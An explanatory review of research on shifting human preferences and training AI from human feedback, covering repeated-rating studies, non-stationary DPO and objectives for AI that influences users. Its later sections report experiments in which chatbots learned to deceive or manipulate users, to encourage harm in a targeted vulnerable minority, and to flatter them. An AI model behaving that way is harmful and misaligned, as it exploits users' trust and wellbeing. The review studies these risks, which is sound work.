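People who act on an answer may not find out that a better option existed. In one of the failures of RLHS, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with simulated hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and described it as the only suitable option. The customer bought it, and it had adjustable racks as promised. The researchers scored the purchase 0.81 instead of 1, but using the dishwasher would not show the customer that a suitable model cost $180 less. Liang and colleagues also tried a version of the training in which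 the rater learns about every option, including those the customer did not buy. Real customers rarely get that information, so they may stay satisfied with advice that led them to overpay.

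## When someone answers differently the second time, is it change or noise?

The student with the laptop lowered their rating for an obvious reason. Often, though, a person's second answer differs from their first even though nothing happened in between to explain it. Response instability means giving different answers to the same question at different times, whatever the cause. The cause matters for training because developers should stop relying on the first answer if the second reflects a new preference, but average the two if both are noisy readings of one preference.

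### How a fixed preference produces different answers

Suppose someone has a 70% chance of choosing reply A over reply B every time they see the pair. They have a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of picking A and then B, and the same chance of picking B and then A. They therefore give different answers 42% of the time, although their preference never changes. Even someone with a 90% chance of choosing A gives different answers 18% of the time.

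Asking someone the same question twice reveals very little about whether their preference has changed. In a large group, the direction of the switches helps separate change from noise, because noise alone produces about as many switches from A to B as from B to A. If everyone's chance of choosing A falls from 70% to 40%, 42% of people switch from A to B and only 12% switch the other way. But if half the group comes to like A more and the other half less, the switches can balance out and look like noise.

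Asking the same question twice within each session avoids this problem, because a lasting change in preference is unlikely within a few minutes. The table shows how often three hypothetical people would contradict themselves over five sessions.

| Chance of choosing A | Same session | Neighbouring sessions | First and last sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 90% on some days and 50% on others, at random | 34% | 42% | 42% |
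| Falls steadily from 70% to 30% | 46% | 48% | 58% |

The second person's mood varies from day to day, so their answers are more consistent within a session than between sessions, but a longer gap between sessions makes no difference. Only the third person, whose preference drifts, answers less consistently as the gap grows.

Small drifts are hard to detect this way. Disagreement between two sessions exceeds the average disagreement within them by the square of the change in probability. A fall from 70% to 30% adds 16 percentage points, but a fall from 70% to 60% adds only 1, and a study would need tens of thousands of repeated answers to detect that reliably. The method also fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it within a session to seem consistent, because ordinary noise between sessions then looks like drift.

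### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Moral Change or Noise?* (November 2025) reports a study in which researchers at Duke and Carnegie Mellon universities showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked who should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session. Six pairs came up twice in every session, so someone who finished all five sessions judged each of these pairs ten times. The software shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the two patients to make these repeats harder to recognise.

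The five sessions were about 45 hours apart on average and took a little over eight days in total. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 did so in all five. The results cover the 404, who were probably more careful than those who dropped out.

On average, participants departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. These rates count answers that differ from a person's most common answer, so they can't be compared directly with the 42% in the example. Someone with a fixed 70% preference would depart from their usual choice about 30% of the time, so participants were, on average, more consistent than that.

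The published rates combine repeats from the same session with repeats from different sessions. Comparing the two could separate noise from drift, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The data are public, so other researchers could still make it.

### Did the participants really change?

The researchers argue that the instability was not just random noise, because people were less consistent on pairs they found difficult. But a person whose preferences never change would show the same pattern. In the Bradley-Terry model, two patients with nearly equal scores each have about a 50% chance of being chosen, so answers vary most on those pairs.

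The researchers found better evidence of change by fitting a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and comparing the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Predictions for the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart. A model based on 60 answers contains a lot of error, but the error should be about as large for sessions two days apart as for sessions eight days apart, so noise alone does not easily explain the decline. The effect was weak, however. The rank correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was −0.12.

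Other signs of change are less convincing. The researchers split participants at the median on how consistently they answered the repeated pairs, and again on how well their models from successive sessions agreed. Among the 153 people in the less stable half of both splits, the total shift in how they weighed the facts grew strongly over the sessions. But this total is a sum of squared changes, so it can only increase, even if a person's weights fluctuate around the same values.

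People who answered the repeated pairs consistently tended to rely more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have got tired and taken a shortcut, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers. Or practice may have helped them work out what they believed, which would make the later answers better. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons. No AI was involved in the task, so the study doesn't cover changes that an AI might cause.

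### What instability does to predictions

The researchers also trained a small Bradley-Terry model for each participant and tested it on answers left out of its training. These models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an old language model, trained on everyone's answers together.

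Noise could produce these gaps without any drift. If someone has a fixed 70% preference for one option, even a perfect model will predict their answer wrongly 30% of the time. Drift should make a model less accurate as its training data get older. When models were trained on one session and tested on later ones, errors for the least stable group rose significantly over time in three of four cases.

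A regression in the paper's appendix implies that, between the 10th and the 240th later question, the error of models trained on the first session rose by only about 4 points for this group and about 2 points for the most stable group. Over roughly a week, the effect of drift was therefore small compared with the constant gap between consistent and inconsistent people. It could be larger over months, and people may be more or less consistent about AI replies than about kidneys.

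### The same AI reply, scored twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated judgements in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

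By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure is a poor measure of instability because the researchers first matched pairs by prompt alone. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contained identical replies. The other 71 contained different replies, whose scores can reasonably differ. A check on a wider pool of PRISM pairs found 55% inconsistent, perhaps for the same reason, since participants usually saw several replies to each prompt.

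In 44 cases the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. The two scores differed by 35 points on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues used their own judgement to classify the reasons:

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person had no real opinion | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| The opinion depended on what came to mind | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
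| Carelessness or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that just repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These cases show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The paper doesn't report the time between repeated ratings, but PRISM took participants 70 minutes on average, so most repeats were probably no more than about an hour apart. The inconsistencies are therefore evidence of noise within a session and provide almost no evidence about drift over months.

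Inconsistent scores don't always produce inconsistent training data. Suppose someone scores a greeting 50 and an alternative 40, then later scores them 100 and 90. Both scores rise by 50 points, but a reward model trained on pairs receives the same choice both times.

Two prompts in PluriHarms asked, in different words, how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated them 100 and 0, and the averages across all raters were about 80 and 65. Random noise would have cancelled out in the averages, so the wording must have affected people's judgements, a problem that more data would not solve.

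Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. But the researchers measured consistency here by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, so someone who separates mild prompts from severe ones could look inconsistent. The result shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were better. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

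Measuring noise properly would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and, where possible, in a different session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. To measure drift in how people judge an assistant, a developer would also need to repeat some items weeks or months later.

### Giving older choices less weight

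If preferences really do drift, a developer can give recent choices more influence. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose non-stationary DPO, which they first released in 2024. It uses ordinary direct preference optimisation but multiplies the penalty for each choice by a weight that depends on its age:

loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(β × [log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))])

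The sum runs over all recorded choices. As before, p and p₀ are a reply's probabilities under the trained and starting models, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model can move. T is the present time step, and t is the step at which the person made the choice. The number γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a choice from the latest step has a weight of 1, which halves about every 13.5 steps and falls to about 0.006 after 99 steps. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

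If people's answers vary only because of noise, this weighting throws away useful data. With 100 equally large steps and γ = 0.95, a weighted average is about as precise as an ordinary average over 39 steps. Son and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much reward their method loses compared with the best possible model. For a given amount of drift, halving this limit takes about 16 times as much data, whereas standard methods need four times as much when preferences are stable.

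The experiments on non-stationary direct preference optimization (DPO) used only simulated preference drift, and the language model trained was Llama-2-7B. In one experiment, preferences on global issues moved gradually over 100 steps from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.

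In other experiments, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain step and a different one supplied them afterwards. The advantage of discounting old data reached as much as 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the preferences. When there was no switch, the two methods performed equally well. But a reward model always gives the same pair the same label, so this test included none of the inconsistency found in people and probably understates the harm of discounting old data.

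A developer would also have to choose γ without knowing how fast preferences are changing. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the step at which they had made the preferences switch, but nobody has that information about real users.

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with drift over much shorter periods. It trains an AI using scores that a person gives in real time, and assumes that the person's standards shift during the task but stay roughly constant for a few seconds. The method compares only scores from the same five-second window and ignores small differences. This corrects for a rater becoming stricter or more lenient, but not for a rater coming to prefer a different kind of behaviour.

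### Calendar time and time with the assistant

Non-stationary DPO tracks calendar time across a whole population, but studying long-term use of an assistant requires tracking how far each person is into their relationship with it. If two people rate the same replies on the same day, the method gives their choices equal weight, even if one is in their first session and the other is in their hundredth.

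In the example of the angry email from the beginning, suppose 73% of newcomers prefer the warm reply, but only 43% of people who have used the assistant for a month do. If each group always supplies half the ratings, 58% of the choices favour the warm reply every month. The data therefore contain no drift over calendar time, so changing γ makes no systematic difference, even though the majority preference reverses between a user's first session and the end of their first month.

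Now suppose the assistant becomes popular and newcomers supply 80% of the ratings. The share favouring the warm reply rises to 67%, although neither group has changed its mind. Non-stationary DPO would treat this as a change in taste and give the newer ratings more weight. The assistant would become warmer because more of its raters were too new to have tired of the warmth.

Calendar time still matters when events or fashions change what everyone wants. But most PRISM-X participants still endorsed the wishes for AI they had written two years earlier, so general wishes, at least, may change slowly. We also can't learn much from such changes about how a person's judgement of a particular assistant changes with use.

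If a reward model took the user's session number as an extra input, it could learn that the warm reply scores higher in session 1 and the plain one in session 100, without treating either preference as out of date. Son and colleagues tried something similar by adding the time step to the prompt in ordinary DPO, and it helped little. However, they tested the model on step 101, which never appeared in its training data. A dataset that followed enough long-term users would include many examples from session 100, so a model would have a better chance of learning what people want at that stage.

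## What if the AI changes the preferences it is judged by?

A reward model given the session number could learn that people's judgements change with use, but not why. Someone who prefers plain replies in the first week and warm ones in the third month may have discovered what suits them, or three months of warm replies may have made them want warmth. The second would be preference influence, a change in a person's preferences caused by the AI's behaviour.

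Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this problem. A thousand ratings from the third month measure the new preference more precisely than ten do. But if the assistant helped create that preference, training on it partly rewards the assistant for its own influence.

### Choosing an AI after five minutes with one

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI makes people more willing to do it again. In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned each person a partner at random, regardless of that choice, and the two exchanged messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and everyone knew whether their partner was an AI or a person.

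In the main analysis of 944 people, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said afterwards that they would pick an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The difference appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human.

This comparison can make the AI look more persuasive than it was. Going by the paper's participant counts, 67.7% of the AI group had wanted an AI at the start, so the share rose by only 2.4 points. In the human group, the share wanting an AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. Most of the gap therefore came from people who switched to preferring a human after talking to one, perhaps because they rated their listeners as much less judgemental than they had expected. The question's wording also changed slightly, from "another participant" to "a human stranger", which may have affected both groups.

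The AI changed what people believed about it. They rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. After the conversation, people who had wanted a human thought about as highly of AI support as people who chose an AI had beforehand.

The AI beat human listeners on every measure only among people who had chosen an AI, although a language model scored its replies as equally empathetic towards people who had wanted a human. If talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one, and people who choose an AI rate it higher, ratings could rise with use even if the replies stay the same. Shi and colleagues did not test this whole loop, and people who choose an AI may differ from others in ways that affect their ratings.

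### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

Five minutes is too short to show a lasting change, so Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial run with OpenAI. This is the trial in which every group used a chatbot, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed it earlier. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes, but this ranged from about 1 minute to almost 28 from person to person. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal prompts, non-personal prompts or subjects of their own choice. A personal prompt might ask for help reflecting on what the user was grateful for, while a non-personal one might be about the history of technology.

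Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both a chatbot and a human.

| Subject of conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

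Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences moved towards AI only when conversations turned personal, but the group that chose its own subjects complicates this conclusion. Its shift towards AI was nearly as large as the personal group's, although only 9.6% of its conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43.1% of the personal group's. A few such conversations may be enough, or people may warm to an AI when they can use it as they like. However, the fall in this group's preference for humans was not reliably larger than the non-personal group's.

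The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so a change in the season or the news is unlikely to explain the differences between groups. But the personal group's preference for AI started 11 points higher than the non-personal group's, a gap that would rarely arise by chance with about 330 people in each. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but that can't correct for every difference between the people who stayed in each group.

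People whose AI validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with about twice the odds of that choice. This correlation may not be causal, since someone who is already warming to an AI may tell it about more problems and so receive more validation. If validation does cause the shift, training on single-session ratings could increase it, because people tend to rate validating replies highly.

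A change in preference is not necessarily harmful. Fang and colleagues found that, for the same amount of daily use, people in the personal group were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but less emotionally dependent on the AI. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence, even though the non-personal group as a whole did not come to prefer AI for personal issues. So a growing preference for AI and growing dependence on it can occur in different people.

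The result fits a four-week trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) that varied an AI's warmth. People who used the sociable versions became more inclined to seek companionship from an AI. Both trials measured what people said they would do, and neither lasted long enough to show whether the change continues for months.

### Comparing a new model with the one it replaced

Some evidence about longer use comes from people who lost a model they had grown used to. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts about two updates. Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023, and ChatGPT moved to GPT-5 in August 2025. They compared posts from the 30 days before each update with posts from the 30 days after.

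The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that users who thought their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports a similar analysis of 1,482 posts from people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, many of whom described its loss in the language of bereavement.

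These posts suggest that long-term users compare a new model with the one they lost, which newcomers can't do. If a developer asked both groups to rate GPT-5, their ratings would differ partly because of the attachment GPT-4o had created. Training on the long-term users' ratings would push GPT-5 back towards GPT-4o's style.

The evidence doesn't establish that use changed anyone's preferences. Replika users lost a feature that many of them may have wanted from the start, and people could have disliked GPT-5 for its own faults. The studies counted posts and did not follow the same people over time. Upset users are also more likely to post. De Freitas notes that Reddit users are not representative and that words such as "depressed" are not a clinical assessment.

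He recommends that companies minimise updates that change a model's warmth or personality. This would spare attached users some distress. But if the original model was too warm, it would also preserve that mistake to satisfy preferences that the mistake may have helped to form.

### A reward that depends on who is judging

Carroll and colleagues build their account of changing preferences on the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps. In the ordinary version, the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state θ (theta), which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions:

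probability of the next state and cognitive state = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

reward as judged in cognitive state θ = R_θ(s, a, s′)

An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person judges it. A developer then has to decide which judgement counts, and there are three obvious candidates for a period of H steps:

initial reward = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

real-time reward = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

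final reward = Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Each sum runs over every step from t = 0 to H − 1. Initial reward scores every step by the person's first standard, real-time reward scores each step by the standard they have at that step, and final reward scores every step by their last standard.

### One person, three different answers

Suppose a user talks to an assistant every evening about their day, and the assistant must follow one of three policies throughout. Under the plain policy, it gives practical help. Under the warm policy, it listens and sympathises. Under the companion policy, it presents itself as the user's closest friend. The plain policy doesn't change the user's preferences, but a month of either of the other two does. The invented numbers below show how the user would value a month of each policy in each cognitive state.

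| Who is judging | Plain | Warm | Companion | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| The same person, used to the warm assistant | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| The same person, used to the companion | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Over two months, the companion policy has a real-time reward of 11, because the newcomer rates the first month 1 and, after their preferences change, rates the second month 10. Its final reward is 20, because the changed person rates both months 10. The other totals are calculated the same way.

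| Objective over two months | Plain | Warm | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | **10** | 8 | 2 |
| Real-time reward | 10 | **12** | 11 |
| Final reward | 10 | 16 | **20** |

Each objective selects a different policy, although all three use accurate ratings from the same person. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every standard the person could come to have. Better measurement wouldn't help, because the example assumes that the developer knows every number in the table.

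### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious flaw in each. The table applies them to the two-month example.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Warm | Permits influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Companion | Permits any influence that ends in approval |
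| Initial reward | The newcomer | Plain | Can prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Plain | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | Plain | Also forbids teaching, and often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Plain | Permits quick influence and prevents useful planning |
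| Privileged reward | A version of the person that someone selects | Depends on the version | Someone has to decide which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | No assistant | Forbids almost everything when the versions disagree |

Final reward is appealing because people often understand an experience better afterwards. A student who has learned that a laptop's battery is poor can better judge the advice to buy it. But this objective relies entirely on the person's later judgement, even if the AI persuaded them into it. In the example, it favours the companion even if the assistant plans only one month ahead. A developer who replaced first-day ratings with third-month ratings would move towards this objective, correcting some uninformed judgements but accepting some manipulated ones.

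Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF already resembles final reward within a conversation, because raters judge a reply after reading it, by which time it may have flattered or misled them. Over months, ratings from a single session act more like initial reward.

Initial reward seems safer because the AI gains nothing by changing the person's preferences. But it can cause what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the early preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot keeps encouraging these patterns, which he would otherwise have come to question. Retraining it later may not help, because by then he may sincerely ask for more of that encouragement.

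Initial reward can also produce influence as a side effect. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and he becomes someone who hates being a poet. The assistant keeps pushing him to write because only his original wishes count.

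Natural-shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both use a world without the AI as their reference. The user in the example would not have changed without an assistant, so the plain policy is the best choice under both objectives. If the user would have grown more bitter or isolated without one, natural-shifts reward would score the assistant by that bitter person's standards, while constrained real-time reward would rule out preventing the change.

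Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD (“UD” stands for “unambiguously desirable”), allows influence if every possible version of the person considers the policy at least as good as having no AI. If several policies pass this test, it selects one that can't be improved for any version without becoming worse for another. In the example, none of the assistants passes. The newcomer would rather have no assistant than the companion, and someone used to the companion would rather have none than either of the others. The plain policy therefore fails because of objections from a version of the person who would exist only if the assistant had followed a different policy.

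### Does planning further ahead help?

For real-time reward, the answer also depends on how far ahead the developer looks. Over one month, the plain policy scores highest with 5, compared with 4 for the warm policy and 1 for the companion. Over two months, the warm policy scores highest. Over three, the companion does, with 21, compared with 20 for the warm policy and 15 for the plain one. The newcomer's dislike of the companion lowers its total by the same amount however long the period, while each extra month adds 10 points of approval.

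Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple case in which a person has two possible standards and cannot return to the first. If a policy that influences the person can earn a higher long-run average reward than any policy that doesn't, the best policy over a long enough period always includes influence. Longer periods also give an AI time for kinds of influence that take many steps.

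However, planning further ahead can remove some bad incentives. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust a website's recommendations less next week. A system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait, whereas one that plans further ahead may avoid it because of the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason. Planning further ahead helps if people eventually notice and dislike what the AI did to them, but makes things worse if they come to approve of it.

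### Learning which users to manipulate

In the example, a developer writes down the assistant's three policies in advance, but a real model can discover a manipulative policy that nobody suggested. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) with small language models that they trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

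In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned not to mention the dangers, which made users more likely to try it. This is an example of optimizing the real-time objective over just two turns. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup was unrealistic.

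Their most important result concerns a simulated therapy chatbot. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of things such as drug use or violence. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The remedies they tried worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data improved the models' scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In a booking task, when another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk customers out of booking. Models that behaved badly with the targeted users often scored normally on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

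No real people took part in these experiments, and most of the manipulation exploited existing weaknesses without creating new preferences. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. So the experiments don't confirm that longer planning makes manipulation worse.

Five months after this paper appeared, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had flattered so many people that complaints began almost immediately. An AI that manipulated only 2% of users would draw far fewer complaints. Even if it lowered those users' wellbeing by one standard deviation, the average for all users would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well below what the month-long trials could detect.

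### When is influence welcome?

To address this problem, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging an AI by its effects on a person over time. Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI with someone's goals while taking into account how the AI and the person influence each other. The opposite is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape what users want or perceive in ways that earn it short-term rewards at the expense of their long-term wellbeing. For example, a companion app might make people feel guilty to discourage them from deleting it.

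Kirk and colleagues base their standard on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of connection with others). An assistant that writes every difficult email satisfies its user today but may leave them less able to write one themselves. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that some assistants should make help a little harder to get. An AI that comforts a lonely person may also meet part of their need for connection while making them less likely to seek out other people.

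In DR-MDP terms, this proposal resembles a privileged reward because it ranks certain needs above what users currently say they want. Researchers can measure those needs outside the conversation, where a persuasive AI has less direct control over the answers. But the theory has no rule for weighing comfort against loss of human contact. Kirk and colleagues also admit that it is hard to distinguish a legitimate change in preferences from undue influence. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment.

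One reply is that people often want an AI to change them. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main reason to use a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. Kirk and colleagues accept this and say that a well-designed AI could help someone "become more of who they want to be".

The numbers in the two-month example could equally describe someone learning French. The plain policy translates everything, the warm one adds explanations, and the companion policy becomes a strict tutor who makes the learner try first. At first the learner finds the tutor tiresome and rates it 1. A month later they rate it 10 and would rather struggle alone than go back to instant translations. Final reward still selects the policy that changes the person most, but here most people would approve of the choice. Under initial reward, the learner would never get the tutor. The ratings are the same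 in both stories, so no formula that uses only the ratings can distinguish a good teacher from a manipulative friend.

In the 28-day trial, some people may have come to prefer AI because they learned that it was better at listening than they had thought. Others may have come to find their friends harsh after weeks of constant validation. Both groups would have given the same answer in the final survey, so a developer would need to know how the preference changed to tell them apart. Kirk and colleagues favour influence through sound arguments and relevant information, when the user has asked for it. They also want safeguards against relationships that users "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them".

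Asking people in advance how they want to change would help, although the DR-MDP can't directly represent such wishes. Even then, people can change their minds about what they asked for. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. If a doctor has since told her that the diet was unnecessary, the assistant should probably order it. If the assistant itself has spent the past month soothing her worries about her health, the same request deserves less weight.

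## How can judgements be gathered over months and used in training?

A developer deciding how much weight to give Alice's latest request would want to know what happened to her in the previous month, which single-session data don't record. Researchers have several ways to collect this history, but using it in training is harder because a reward model scores one reply at a time, while a month of use produces one outcome from hundreds of replies.

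### Five ways to follow people

The table compares five designs, each with a study of AI assistants as an example.

| Design | What it can show | How long it has run | Dropout | Privacy | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ratings under randomised exposure | Whether a style of AI causes ratings to rise or fall | Four weeks (the British trial of sociable AI) | 9% left before the last session | Researchers store a month of personal conversations | Paid volunteers who accept a fixed schedule |
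| Delayed re-rating | Whether someone changes their mind about the same reply | Two weeks, with 44 hours between ratings on average (BITE) | 111 of 182 conversations got no second rating | Software reads chats and emails | People willing to install it, and replies that match a later email |
| Re-recruiting earlier raters | Whether first impressions differ years apart | 22 months (PRISM-X) | 970 of 1,500 people did not take part again | Someone must keep records that link the two studies | People who are still reachable and interested |
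| Withdrawal | What regular use does to the rest of life | Fourteen days, plus a survey two weeks later (the break from ChatGPT) | 14% and 26% in the two groups | An extension blocks websites and checks accounts | People willing to give up AI for money |
| Usage logs | What people do when nobody sets a schedule | About a year (thumbs ratings of Claude), without following individuals | People who leave vanish from the data | The company analyses private conversations | Current users and, for ratings, only those who click |

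Because the British trial and the break from ChatGPT used random assignment, they can show what caused a change. A delayed rating shows that someone changed their mind but not why, and usage logs mix the assistant's effects with those of everything else in users' lives. A drawback of experiments is that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may talk to an AI differently (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term Measurements*). Logs of ordinary use avoid much of this problem, but private companies own most of them.

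One study could randomly assign each participant an AI to use for a month. Participants would then rescore some of the replies from their first week, without seeing their old scores, and choose between their own AI and the alternatives. This would help distinguish people who are bored with a product from people who have changed their minds about its replies.

### How dropout can raise an average

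Suppose 100 people start using an assistant. After three months, 30 of the least satisfied have left, and the rest all rate it 5 points lower than they did at the start.

| | First month | Third month |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 60 people rate it 80 | 60 people rate it 75 |
| Dissatisfied users | 40 people rate it 40 | 10 people rate it 35 |
| Average rating | 64 | 69.3 |

The average rises by more than 5 points even though no user's rating rose. If a second assistant received the same ratings but kept all 100 users, its average in the third month would be 59. A developer who compared only average ratings would therefore prefer the assistant that lost 30 users.

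Comparing the same people at both times solves part of the problem. The 70 who stayed gave an average rating of 74.3 at the start, so their ratings fell by 5 points. But this comparison can't show how opinion changed among the 30 who left. It may have fallen by 30 points in the week before they quit, and only a final survey of people who leave would detect that.

Even low dropout leaves some uncertainty. If 9% of a group is missing and ratings run from 0 to 100, the full group's average would be 9 points higher if the missing people had all answered 100 than if they had all answered 0. Either extreme is very unlikely, but this possible error is why researchers check whether similar numbers of people left each group.

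### What would longer studies cost?

The British trial enrolled 2,028 people for 20 sessions of 5 to 10 minutes each. If everyone attended every session and the average length was 7.5 minutes, the sessions would total 5,070 hours and cost about £61,000 at £12 an hour. This estimate leaves out bonuses, surveys, platform fees, computing and researchers' salaries.

Extending the same schedule to 26 weeks would raise total pay for participants to about £395,000. A cheaper study could let people use the assistant whenever they liked and pay for one rated session a week, which would cost about £79,000. For a large AI company, dropout is probably a bigger obstacle than money. If 9% of the remaining participants left every four weeks, only about 54% would still be taking part after 26 weeks, and the results would depend heavily on who stayed.

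Most of the trials that Mitchell and colleagues list lasted three or four weeks. The longest is a 12-week study of intimacy and self-disclosure by Skjuve and colleagues (2023). Mitchell and colleagues call it a randomised controlled trial but do not say what it randomised, so it may not have compared different kinds of AI. They also call for new preference datasets that cover longer periods.

Websites and apps have run much longer experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most experiments at these companies last between three days and three months, but Facebook and Pinterest have each tested a feature for more than a year, and researchers followed the effects of advertising on Pandora, a music service, for 21 months. These experiments mainly measured visits,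 time spent and revenue, and none measured whether people still stood by an earlier judgement.

### Synthetic conversations over many sessions

Language models can write months of imaginary conversations in a few hours, and some benchmarks consist of such histories. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 756 of them. In each, a simulated user has eight sessions with an assistant and then makes a new request. The model under test has to work out what the user wants this time and write a suitable reply.

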